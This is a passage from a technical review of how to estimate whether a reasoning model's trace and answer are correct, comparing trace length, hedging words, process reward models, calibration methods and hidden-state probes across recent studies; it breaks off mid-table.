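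The AUROCs for trace profiles and pivotal tokens don't conflict with the failure of weighting either, because they mix easy and hard questions, while a vote only compares traces of the same question. Scores like these may therefore be more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing an answer. But when several traces are available, agreement between them can also be used to decide when to abstain, and Althoubi's combination of six signals did no better than agreement alone on the four benchmarks not used to fit it. Its AUROC on those benchmarks was lower by an average of 0.0003.

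## How much do trace length and words of doubt reveal?

Scores built from token probabilities need a provider that returns them, while a count of the tokens in the trace is available almost everywhere. Devic and colleagues found that after reasoning training, a model's answers are more often right when their traces are shorter. They tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and two smaller ones, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten question sets with three prompts. On average, ranking answers by trace length, shortest first, came within 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC of ranking them by stated confidence. Length did about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

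The two signals also work well together. Devic and colleagues rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the answers to a dataset, written $z$ here, and added them, with length counting against the answer:

$$s=z(\text{stated confidence})-z(\text{length})$$

For the 32-billion-parameter models, this sum beat both of its parts in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Computing the means and variances it uses requires a batch of answers, but nobody has to grade them.

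Trace length doesn't show where a mistake is. In the greatest common divisor example, the correct trace takes three lines. Writing 157 for the first remainder makes it six lines long, so its length would correctly suggest an error. Writing 154 instead would end the trace after two lines, because 154 divides 462 exactly, and the wrong answer would look more reliable than the right one.

### Why are longer traces wrong more often?

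Hard questions probably need more steps and also produce more mistakes. Devic and colleagues tested whether difficulty fully explains the link between length and mistakes, using 10,000 mathematics questions with difficulty ratings based on GPT-4o's judgments. Within each difficulty level, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. This control is rough, since questions at the same level still differ in difficulty. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* uses a stricter control, comparing attempts at the same question, and reports that length still had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72.

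The training algorithm could also be responsible. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning models, divides each response's contribution to the training objective by the response's length. This favors short right answers and long wrong ones, the pattern in question. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 to 0.59 in both runs, so the division isn't necessary for the effect. But the rise is small, and about 70% of it in the Dr. GRPO run came from two sets of trivia questions. The AUROC of stated confidence fell in the same runs, from 0.62 to 0.57 or less.

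Devic and colleagues' own explanation is forking tokens, which tend to appear where the trace could easily have gone another way. For each token in the vocabulary, they average the entropy of the model's next-token distribution across the positions where that token appears. Words like "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" have high averages. For OpenThinker2-32B, one of the reasoning models, counting the 50 highest-entropy tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, but the researchers used the marked answers to pick the best word for each dataset.

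One weakness of this explanation is that the number of forking tokens and the length of the trace are nearly the same signal. Their median rank correlation is above 0.8, and adding length to the count raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The correlation can't show whether forks make traces longer or longer traces simply contain more forks.

### The dispute over reasoning training

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and accuracy. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning models would show a stronger link between the two, but found no difference on the open-ended problems of MATH-500. The average AUROC of length was 0.872 for the four set-ups with reasoning and 0.878 for the four without. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929.

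Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Trace length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice and knowledge questions. Part of the gap between the two formats comes from lucky guesses, which lower the AUROC of any signal on a multiple-choice test.

Format can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA and NonambigQA are free-response sets, and length had an AUROC of only 0.54 and 0.43 on them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any reinforcement learning. The usefulness of length probably depends on whether the model writes a derivation whose length can vary. A model without reasoning training does that on competition mathematics, but it may answer a trivia question in one line. Reasoning training makes it write a trace for the trivia question too. If so, both results are correct,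 and reasoning training is one way to get a useful length signal but not the only way.

Length also transferred worst of the signals Althoubi measured. Its AUROC fell in all eight set-ups, by 0.079 to 0.220, between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks. No other signal fell by more in six of the set-ups, and length was within 0.003 of the worst in the other two. Some of the fall is due to guessing on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, but guessing also affects agreement, whose AUROC fell less. A fixed cut-off would transfer even less well, since 5,000 tokens may be a short trace for an olympiad problem and a very long one for a trivia question.

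### Confidence scores that measure length

If length predicts correctness, any score that depends on length will seem to predict correctness too. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* tests this for DeepConf's lowest-window score, using 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model produced 16 traces for each of 200 MATH500 and 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROC compares only finished traces of the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect it.

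To remove length, the paper takes the score $s$ and the trace length $T$ (in tokens), subtracts each problem's average from $s$ and from $\ln T$, and fits one slope $\beta$ across all problems. It then ranks the traces by what is left over:

$$e_{it}=(s_{it}-\bar s_i)-\beta\,\bigl(\ln T_{it}-\overline{\ln T}_i\bigr)$$

Here $i$ is the problem and $t$ the trace. If a trace has low confidence only because it is long, $e$ is near zero.

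| AUROC within problems | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

With length removed, the score is no better than chance on either benchmark.

Taking a minimum is part of the reason. For a normal distribution, the lowest of three random draws is on average about 0.85 standard deviations lower than a single draw. Real token confidence drifts slowly, staying above or below its average for long stretches, and a moving average doesn't remove this drift. If the window averages have a standard deviation of 1, going from one window to three lowers the expected minimum by 0.85. If tokens instead fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 5, averaging over 2,048 of them would shrink this by a factor of about 45, to 0.11, and the expected minimum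 would fall by only 0.09.

The paper confirms this within single traces. As the measured part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens, which destroys the drift but keeps every value, reduced the fall to 0.15. In a version with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations but scrambled timing, the lowest average fell by 1.10. So drift alone can produce the fall, even if the model's reasoning doesn't get worse.

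These results come from a small model on fairly easy problems. Only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong finished traces, so the interval around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607. 44% of the finished MATH500 traces were shorter than one window, so their score was just their mean. The paper doesn't claim to refute DeepConf's reported gains, which came from larger models on harder problems.

### Matching and padding

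Token probabilities do better in larger models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small on four benchmarks with 1,000 questions each. It sorted the answers into ten bins by length, computed the AUROC within each bin, and averaged the results. The AUROC for length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected when the traces in a bin are nearly equally long. The AUROC for mean token confidence, the simplest DeepConf score, fell only from about 0.68 to 0.66.

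This contradicts the result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model less directly than it seems to. The bins mix different questions, so some of the remaining 0.66 may come from differences in question difficulty. Braun and colleagues also used the mean, which avoids the problem with minimums. Still, their results suggest that token confidence can carry information that length doesn't. They also show that length works outside the Qwen family, with AUROCs before matching of about 0.70 for Gemma 4 and 0.68 for Magistral.

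Braun and colleagues tested how extra tokens affect a score by padding traces on 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow. Matching can't show this effect, because naturally long traces differ from short ones in other ways. Gemma 4 first answered each question with an empty trace. The researchers then filled the trace with "1, 2, 3, 4" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and forced the same answer after it. At each length, they checked that the model would still choose that answer. The answer's correctness stayed the same, so any systematic change in a score came from the padding.

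Scores summed over tokens rose with every number in the count, and scores averaged over tokens moved toward the value for counting, which is very predictable text. The probability of the first token barely changed. Suppose ten answer tokens have an entropy of 0.5 nats each, and 9,990 counting tokens have 0.01 each. Adding the counting tokens raises the sum from 5 to about 105, making the answer look much less certain, but lowers the mean from 0.5 to about 0.01, making it look much more certain. Dividing by length therefore doesn't make a score independent of length. Real reasoning isn't counting, so the experiment shows how the formulas behave but doesn't measure how much information a real trace's extra tokens contain.

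### Words of doubt

The number of words like "maybe" and "perhaps" in a trace seems to be informative mainly because it reflects the trace's length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that this count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a correction for length. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611, so the density of hedging may carry a little information. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* likewise finds 6.7 words such as "Wait" per thousand tokens in wrong MATH500 traces, compared with 5.8 in correct ones.

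Words of doubt are also a poor guide to whether the model is still undecided. Scalena and colleagues looked at how sentences open before and after the model's answer settles, and found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common openings in both cases.

*SELFDOUBT* uses a ratio of two counts. If a trace $T$ contains $h(T)$ expressions of doubt and $v(T)$ expressions of checking, such as "verify" or "let me check", the hedge-to-verify ratio is

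$$\mathrm{HVR}(T)=\frac{h(T)}{v(T)+1}$$

One method divides the number of hedges in a trace by one plus the number of checks, on the idea that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. A trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checks and 1 if it has five. Both counts tend to grow with length, so the ratio should cancel some of the length effect. Because models differ in vocabulary, the method builds a separate word list for each one from 90 unlabeled traces.

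Across seven models and three mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for length. Adding stated confidence raised these to 0.790 and 0.775, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). With stated confidence added, the ratio's advantage was larger and statistically significant on the four models with full traces (0.798 against 0.766), but the ratio did slightly worse than length on the three commercial models, which return only summaries.

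Traces with no hedges gave the right answer 96.1% of the time. They made up a quarter of all traces, ranging from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Short traces have fewer chances to contain a hedge, so the result may partly reflect length. One person reviewed the 54 apparent errors and judged only eight to be real, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%, but the review didn't cover the 1,330 answers already marked right. The full procedure is 90% accurate on the answers it accepts, compared with about 80% on all questions, so it is useful on these benchmarks. A prompt that discourages hedging could make it unreliable, which the paper doesn't test.

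Training makes expressions of doubt more common but not more informative. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label nine behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 open models, about half of them reasoning models. Expressions of doubt were three to seven times as common in the reasoning models. Across all language models, traces with such expressions were right 13.9 percentage points less often than traces without them. The gap was 16.1 points for vision-language models.

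Most of this seems to reflect the difficulty of the question. Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight attempts by Qwen3-4B at each of 250 MATH-500 problems. Attempts that expressed doubt were about as accurate as the others with reasoning (+0.6 points) and somewhat less accurate without it (−9.4 points). But with reasoning, attempts that corrected an earlier step were 26.7 points more accurate than those that didn't.

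One of the strongest predictors of a correct answer was a label marking traces where the model's expressed certainty fit the strength of its reasoning. Language-model traces with this label were right 99.6% of the time, and those without it 20.0%. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labeling, so it could easily have judged a confident trace well calibrated because the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label was rare on lucky guesses, which suggests it reflects more than the final answer. Even so, the label can't be used as a confidence score when the correct answer is unknown. The labels for doubt are less affected by this problem, since a "maybe" is visible in the text.

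Hedges in the answer itself are no more reliable. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and unprompted hedging had an AUROC of 0.56.

### What a new score should have to pass

1. Researchers should report the AUROC of length alone on the same traces. It costs nothing to compute, and Althoubi and *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* both recommend it.
2. The score should still work among traces of similar length. The bins have to be narrow, since wide ones leave length differences inside them. In *UMAS* (2026), which scores systems of several cooperating models, length alone still had an AUROC of 0.56 within four bins. *UMAS* also measures how much a score adds to a regression that already includes length, which avoids the choice of bins.
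3. It should separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, if anyone means to use it for choosing between attempts.
4. Traces that hit the token limit should be left out or reported separately. They are the longest and usually count as wrong, so they flatter any score that depends on length. A marking program that favors short answers does the same.
5. Padding a trace with irrelevant text should leave the score roughly where it was. A score based on words of doubt should also survive a prompt that changes the model's style without changing its answers.
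6. The test should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, with any threshold fixed on one benchmark before it is tried on another.

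## How can the individual steps of a trace be scored?

Step scores are meant to show where a trace went wrong, which trace length and counts of hedging words can't do because they describe the whole trace. The usual tool is a process reward model (PRM), a language model that takes a question and a partial trace and gives a score after each step. A PRM is normally separate from the model that wrote the trace, so it needs only the trace's full text, but most large commercial providers don't return that text.

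### Is the step right, or will the trace succeed?

A step score can estimate whether the step is correct. It can also estimate the prefix success probability, the chance that continuing from this point ends in a correct answer. For a question $x$ and the steps $s_1,\dots,s_t$ written so far, that is

$$q_t=\Pr(\text{final answer correct}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

Suppose a model writes 157 instead of 147 as the first remainder in the greatest common divisor example. The step is wrong even if the model later corrects it. But if the model rechecks its subtraction in six of ten continuations, finds 147 and reaches the correct answer, 21, then $q_t$ after the error is 0.6. A correct step can also have a low $q_t$. "Both numbers are divisible by 3" is true, but $q_t$ after it is low if the model tends to stop there and answer 3.

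The prefix success probability also depends on which model continues the trace. The 157 is an error whichever model continues, but a stronger model will recover from it more often.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured how much a wrong step lowers the chance of solving a problem. A larger model flagged the first apparent error in each of 800 failed answers by Qwen3-1.7B to hard competition problems. Qwen then retried each problem four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. It succeeded in 13.3% of the attempts that started before the step and 6.9% of those that started after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged step therefore roughly halved the chance of success. Some flagged steps were probably not errors, so real errors may lower it more.

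### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained process reward models (PRMs) to score each step of a solution. People marked the steps of solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The PRM learned to predict the label at the end of each step. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 sampled solutions each, picking the solution with the best PRM score gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

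The training used labels only up to the first wrong step. Steps after a mistake are hard to label anyway. After the 157 error, for example, the line "462 = 2 × 157 + 148" is correct arithmetic but useless. But the training data for such a PRM contains no labeled examples of a model correcting its own mistake.

People and models can also disagree about what makes a reasoning step good. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one model to label the steps of systems that search for documents, and a stronger model to audit the labels. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.82 on answer steps but only 0.12 on reasoning steps. The models judged reasoning steps by whether they added useful information, a vaguer criterion than whether a calculation is right, and these steps made up just 10% of the audit. *LeanPRM* (2026) avoids human and model judgment for proofs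 by taking its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with labels computed by sampling. From each partial solution, a model writes $N$ continuations, and a program counts how many, $K$, reach the known answer. The soft label is $K/N$, an estimate of the prefix success probability. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

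Wang, Li and colleagues checked labels against human judgments of 160 steps. With four continuations, hard labels were 86% accurate, but accuracy fell as the number of continuations $N$ grew because more wrong steps got a label of 1. This happens because a step gets that label if any continuation succeeds. If a wrong step leaves a 10% chance of success, at least one continuation succeeds 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

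Soft labels don't drift like this, but they are noisy. If six of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.75, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{8}}=0.15$$

With eight continuations per step, a step whose true value is 0.75 gets a label of 0.5 or less 11% of the time and a label of 1 about 10% of the time. More continuations would make the labels more accurate, but they take many tokens when traces are long. Labeling one 10,000-token trace at 20 evenly spaced steps takes about 760,000 tokens even with eight continuations per step.

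The resulting PRM still improved voting. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of 500 MATH problems. An unweighted vote got 45.4% of the problems right, and weighting each vote by the PRM's score for the solution got 48.1%. This 2.7-point gain is much larger than the roughly 0.2 points gained by weighting by token confidence, probably because PRM scores can fall close to zero, which nearly removes a bad solution from the vote. The model was also weak by today's standards, so it had more room to improve.

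### From step scores to one score for the trace

To rank whole traces, the step scores have to become one number. Here are the common choices for three invented traces:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 steps at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 19 steps at 0.99, one in the middle at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

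The right way to combine step scores depends on what they estimate. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. For example, a trace of twenty steps scored 0.95 each has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. Under this reading, the product should be lower for longer traces, because each step adds a chance of error.

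If the scores are prefix success probabilities, multiplying them makes no sense, because it counts the same doubt 20 times. The last score already takes every earlier step into account. In theory, $q_t$ is the average of $q_{t+1}$ over all the next steps the model might write, so the true values can rise or fall but have no built-in trend. The minimum is then the lowest point of the trace, even if the model recovered from it. However, a PRM's last score may not reflect an earlier mistake. In the bottom row, the minimum reveals the doubtful step, but the last score and the mean do not.

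Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and by their minimum. When they picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500. But their solutions were short compared with modern traces. A hundred steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.006, and the minimum of many noisy scores also falls as their number grows, as the lowest-window confidence does.

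### Process reward models are too optimistic

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether PRM scores match prefix success probabilities. They collected partial traces from six models, had each model finish its own traces many times, and compared the share of successes with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open PRM. These are the calibration errors (ECE) for four of the models, before and after a correction. The last two are reasoning models, fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1:

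| Model writing the trace | MATH-500, before | After | AIME 2024–25, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of a PRM's error is overestimation. One reason is that its score doesn't depend on which model will continue the text, so a weak model and a strong one get the same score for the same partial trace.

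Standard rescaling methods often failed on the harder AIME problems, because they change all equal scores by the same amount, whatever the question. Park and colleagues instead replaced the PRM's output layer and retrained it for each model on continuations from 500 MATH questions. The new layer predicts quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10% quantile, a value that the true probability should exceed nine times in ten. For a predicted quantile $\hat r$ of level $\beta$ and an observed success share $\tilde p$, the loss is

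$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, predicting 0.2 too high costs 0.18 and predicting 0.2 too low costs 0.02, which pushes the prediction toward caution.

The correction works well on AIME even though it was fitted on easier problems. But some of that gain doesn't require judging steps well. The R1-distilled Qwen model solved only 14% of the AIME problems in this set-up, so uniformly low scores would already be fairly well calibrated. That 14% is also well below the model's usual result, which suggests that a token limit cut many traces short. A PRM's input doesn't include such a limit either.

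### Deciding how many traces to sample or keep

Ranking traces doesn't require calibrated scores, but budgeting does. If each new trace succeeds with probability $p$, then $N$ independent traces all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one success with probability $C$, a system needs

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

traces, rounded up. For $C=0.99$ that is 2 traces at $p=0.9$, 7 at $p=0.5$ and 44 at $p=0.1$. If the PRM gives 0.9 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after two traces and has a 19% chance of a success instead of 99%.

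Park and colleagues call this instance-adaptive scaling and apply it with a maximum of 64 traces. With the original PRM scores, the system sampled barely more than one trace per question, so it was no more accurate than answering once. With the corrected 10% quantile, it used 23% to 64% of the maximum on MATH-500, depending on the model, and lost 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with always sampling 64. On AIME, where traces are longest, it used 91% to 100% of the maximum, so it saved little.

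The same formula can set how many partial traces to keep in beam search. Fixed beam search keeps the eight best partial traces, generates eight possible next steps for each, scores all 64 results and keeps the best eight. The adaptive version keeps only as many as it needs to reach the target. Suppose the two best partial traces have cautious success estimates of 0.4 and 0.3. The first alone would need ten continuations but gets only eight. If the system keeps both and uses the lower estimate, it needs 13 continuations and gets 16, so it can drop the other six traces.

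### A score that comes with its own uncertainty

Ordinary PRM training treats six successes out of eight exactly like 600 out of 800, since both give a target of 0.75. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, propose BetaPRM, which predicts a distribution over the success probability instead of a single value. The distribution is a Beta distribution with a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which sets how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean. With $\alpha=\mu\kappa$ and $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$, the probability of seeing $K$ successes in $N$ continuations is

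$$P(K\mid N)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. Training makes the observed counts as probable as possible. For six successes in eight, the formula gives:

| Predicted mean | $\kappa=40$ (confident) | $\kappa=4$ (unsure) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.036 |

A high concentration $\kappa$ lowers the training loss when the predicted mean is about right and raises it when the mean is wrong. Over many examples, the model should learn to give a high $\kappa$ to steps like those it has predicted well and a low $\kappa$ to the rest. The standard deviation of the prediction is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$, so at a mean of 0.75 it is 0.07 for $\kappa=40$ and 0.19 for $\kappa=4$. The concentration therefore distinguishes a step whose probability is reliably estimated at 0.5 from a step whose probability is uncertain.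 Both have a mean of 0.5, so an ordinary PRM would score them the same.

The training also includes a penalty of $|\mu-K/N|\,\kappa$, which makes $\kappa$ hard to interpret as a literal measure of precision. With 16 continuations, as in the training data, the observed share $K/N$ differs from 0.5 by about 0.1 on average when the true probability is 0.5. The penalty therefore lowers $\kappa$ even when $\mu$ is exactly right.

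Li, Huang and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, using it to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. It beat an ordinary PRM trained on the same data by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. It was no better at detecting wrong steps, so the improvement probably comes from discounting solutions with many uncertain steps.

The uncertainty estimates also saved tokens. The system starts with a few solutions and stops once the top solution's cautious score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Until then, it cuts a strong competing solution at its first weak step and writes new endings from there. Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Replacing the learned uncertainty with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which any PRM can provide, lowered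 accuracy in all eight comparisons, so $\kappa$ seems to add useful information.

### Judging steps without training on steps

A strong general model can also judge steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested FxAI-DM, a 26-billion-parameter model from their own company, FuturixAI, which answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. They asked it whether each step was correct in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. "Raw judge" is the model FxAI-DM builds on, asked the same question:

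| Scorer | AUROC | ECE, no labels | ECE, 100 labels | Brier, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | – | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Raw judge | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |

With 100 labeled solutions, all three scorers reached about the same ECE, so the drop from 0.073 to 0.011 does little to distinguish them. They differ mainly in ranking, where FxAI-DM outperforms a PRM trained specifically for this task. But FxAI-DM is almost four times the size of that PRM, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether training on step labels is worthwhile.

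Calibration on one set of problems may not carry over to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the same model's probabilities for final answers on problems of mixed difficulty. On hard problems, those probabilities averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Park and colleagues found the same overestimation on AIME.

### Carrying confidence forward without a scorer

Some methods build step scores from the model's own confidence and need no PRM. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, average token probabilities within each step, using attention weights to leave out tokens that have little connection to the previous step. This gives a step confidence $q_i$, which then updates a running total:

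$$p_i=\delta q_i+(1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

The final value is the confidence in the answer. The formula is meant to stop a confident ending from hiding early doubt, but early steps lose weight quickly. Suppose the first of ten steps has a confidence of 0.30 and the rest have 0.95. With $\delta=0.4$, the first step's weight is $0.6^9$, or 1%, and the final confidence is 0.94. With $\delta=0.2$, the final confidence is 0.86. After 50 steps, the first has practically no weight with either value of $\delta$, so the score for a long trace is effectively an average over the last few steps.

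On Chinese college entrance mathematics with Qwen3-8B, this method had an ECE of 3.6%, compared with 12.2% for self-consistency. On causal reasoning questions with Gemma3-12B, its ECE was 11.0%, compared with 10.1% for an earlier attention-based method. The results cover calibration and likelihood but not AUROC.

*Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk et al., 2025) scores the whole sequence of step confidences with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a quantity changes over time. One rule requires confidence to exceed $\tau$ at some point, and another forbids any drop larger than $\epsilon$. The margin by which the sequence meets or misses a rule becomes the confidence in the answer. For the step confidences 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the first rule with $\tau=0.5$ gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the second with $\epsilon=0.2$ gives −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1.

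There is no obvious reason for such margins to be probabilities. The thresholds come from a search on held-out questions, which can adjust the average margin until it roughly matches the model's accuracy. The best variant had an ECE of 0.056, down from 0.694 for the model's raw confidence, but its Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from reporting 0.5 for every answer. The margins may therefore be little more useful than a constant confidence.

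### A guarantee for the trace and the answer together

Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, don't score steps at all. Their method, CoRAP, returns a small set of traces with their answers, and guarantees how often the set contains a right answer backed by a valid trace. It works as follows:

1. The model samples up to 16 traces. The system keeps those whose average log-probability per token is at least $\lambda_1$.
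2. It stops early once the best trace in the set scores at least $\lambda_2$ and the probability of its answer, given the trace, is at least $\lambda_3$.
3. To choose the thresholds, the system tries many combinations on questions with known answers and reference traces. A question counts as a failure if the set has no trace that is valid and ends in the right answer.
4. It keeps only the combinations that fail significantly less often than a chosen rate $\alpha$, after correcting for the number of combinations. If none passes, it abstains.

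With 1,500 calibration questions and $\alpha=0.3$, a combination with a true failure rate of 30% would fail about 450 times. The probability of 400 or fewer failures would be only about 0.3%, so 400 failures are good evidence that the true rate is below 30%. By the theorem, the chosen thresholds fail on at most a share $\alpha$ of new questions, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the draw of calibration questions. The default $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

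The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee is only as useful as the definition of a valid trace. In the experiments, a trace was valid if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.2. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so a trace that contained the 157 error but still ended in 21 would easily pass. A stricter checker could replace ROUGE-L without changing the theorem, though the sets would probably have to be larger.

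The allowed failure rates are also high. On one group of visual arithmetic questions, sets averaged 2.76 traces at $\alpha=0.4$, which allows up to four in ten sets to contain no acceptable answer. The guarantee holds only on average, over questions like those used for calibration, so it doesn't indicate which sets lack an acceptable answer or which trace in a set to trust.

### Traces that backtrack

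Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, and many step scores handle this badly. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a labeling rule that marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, so the correction of 157 to 147 would count as another mistake. The product and the minimum of the step scores keep the penalty for the original mistake even if the correction scores well. One of the smoothing rules in *Temporalizing Confidence* never lets confidence rise more than a fixed margin above its lowest earlier value.

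This could penalize the better traces, since Nyandwi and colleagues found that a reasoning model was more accurate in attempts where it corrected an earlier step.

Direct evidence on how PRMs score repaired mistakes is thin, but the beam search results from Park and colleagues are suggestive. These are accuracies on MATH-500:

| Model | Best of 64 whole traces | Fixed beam search | Adaptive beam search |
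|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 82.4% | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 86.4% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Choosing between partial traces by their step scores helped all four ordinary models, including two not shown here, and hurt both reasoning models. The scorer may be discarding traces that the model was about to correct, but the adaptive version discards even more and still did better on the reasoning models, using only about a third of the computation. Another possible explanation is that choosing from 64 candidates at every step favors traces that the scorer overrates, and a smaller pool reduces this effect.

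The calibration results also suggest that PRMs overrate reasoning models' traces. On AIME, PRM scores were far too high, and more so for the two reasoning models than for any of the ordinary ones. If the main effect were lowered scores for mistakes that the models later repair, the scores would be too low. Hard problems and unfinished traces could produce the same pattern, so these results don't isolate the effect of backtracking.

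In principle, the prefix success probability is the better target for traces in which the model corrects its own mistakes, because its labels come from continuations in which the model can make those corrections. ProcessBench can't test this because it has only about five labeled steps per solution, and its labels mark the first error, not whether the model recovered. A direct test would need long traces in which people have marked both the mistakes and the corrections.

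## Do a model's hidden states show whether a trace is going right?

A probe is a small classifier that learns, from answers marked for correctness, which hidden states tend to accompany correct answers. It takes the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace, so it requires the model's weights, while a PRM takes the trace's text. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier that could often detect errors that appeared in every sample, which gives some reason to expect a useful signal from hidden states.

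### A probe at each intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again, so one trace can contain several answers to the same question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, turned these intermediate answers into training data:

1. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively" appeared.
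2. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. Chunks without an answer joined a neighboring chunk that had one.
3. They took the hidden state $e_i$ from the last layer at the last token of each chunk.
4. They trained a small network to predict from $e_i$ whether the chunk's answer was right.

In 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the best network had no hidden layer at all. It is then a weighted sum of the numbers in $e_i$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts to a probability:

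$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot e_i+b)$$

DeepSeek fine-tuned five of the six models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on DeepSeek-R1 traces. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. These are the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the ECE in brackets. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
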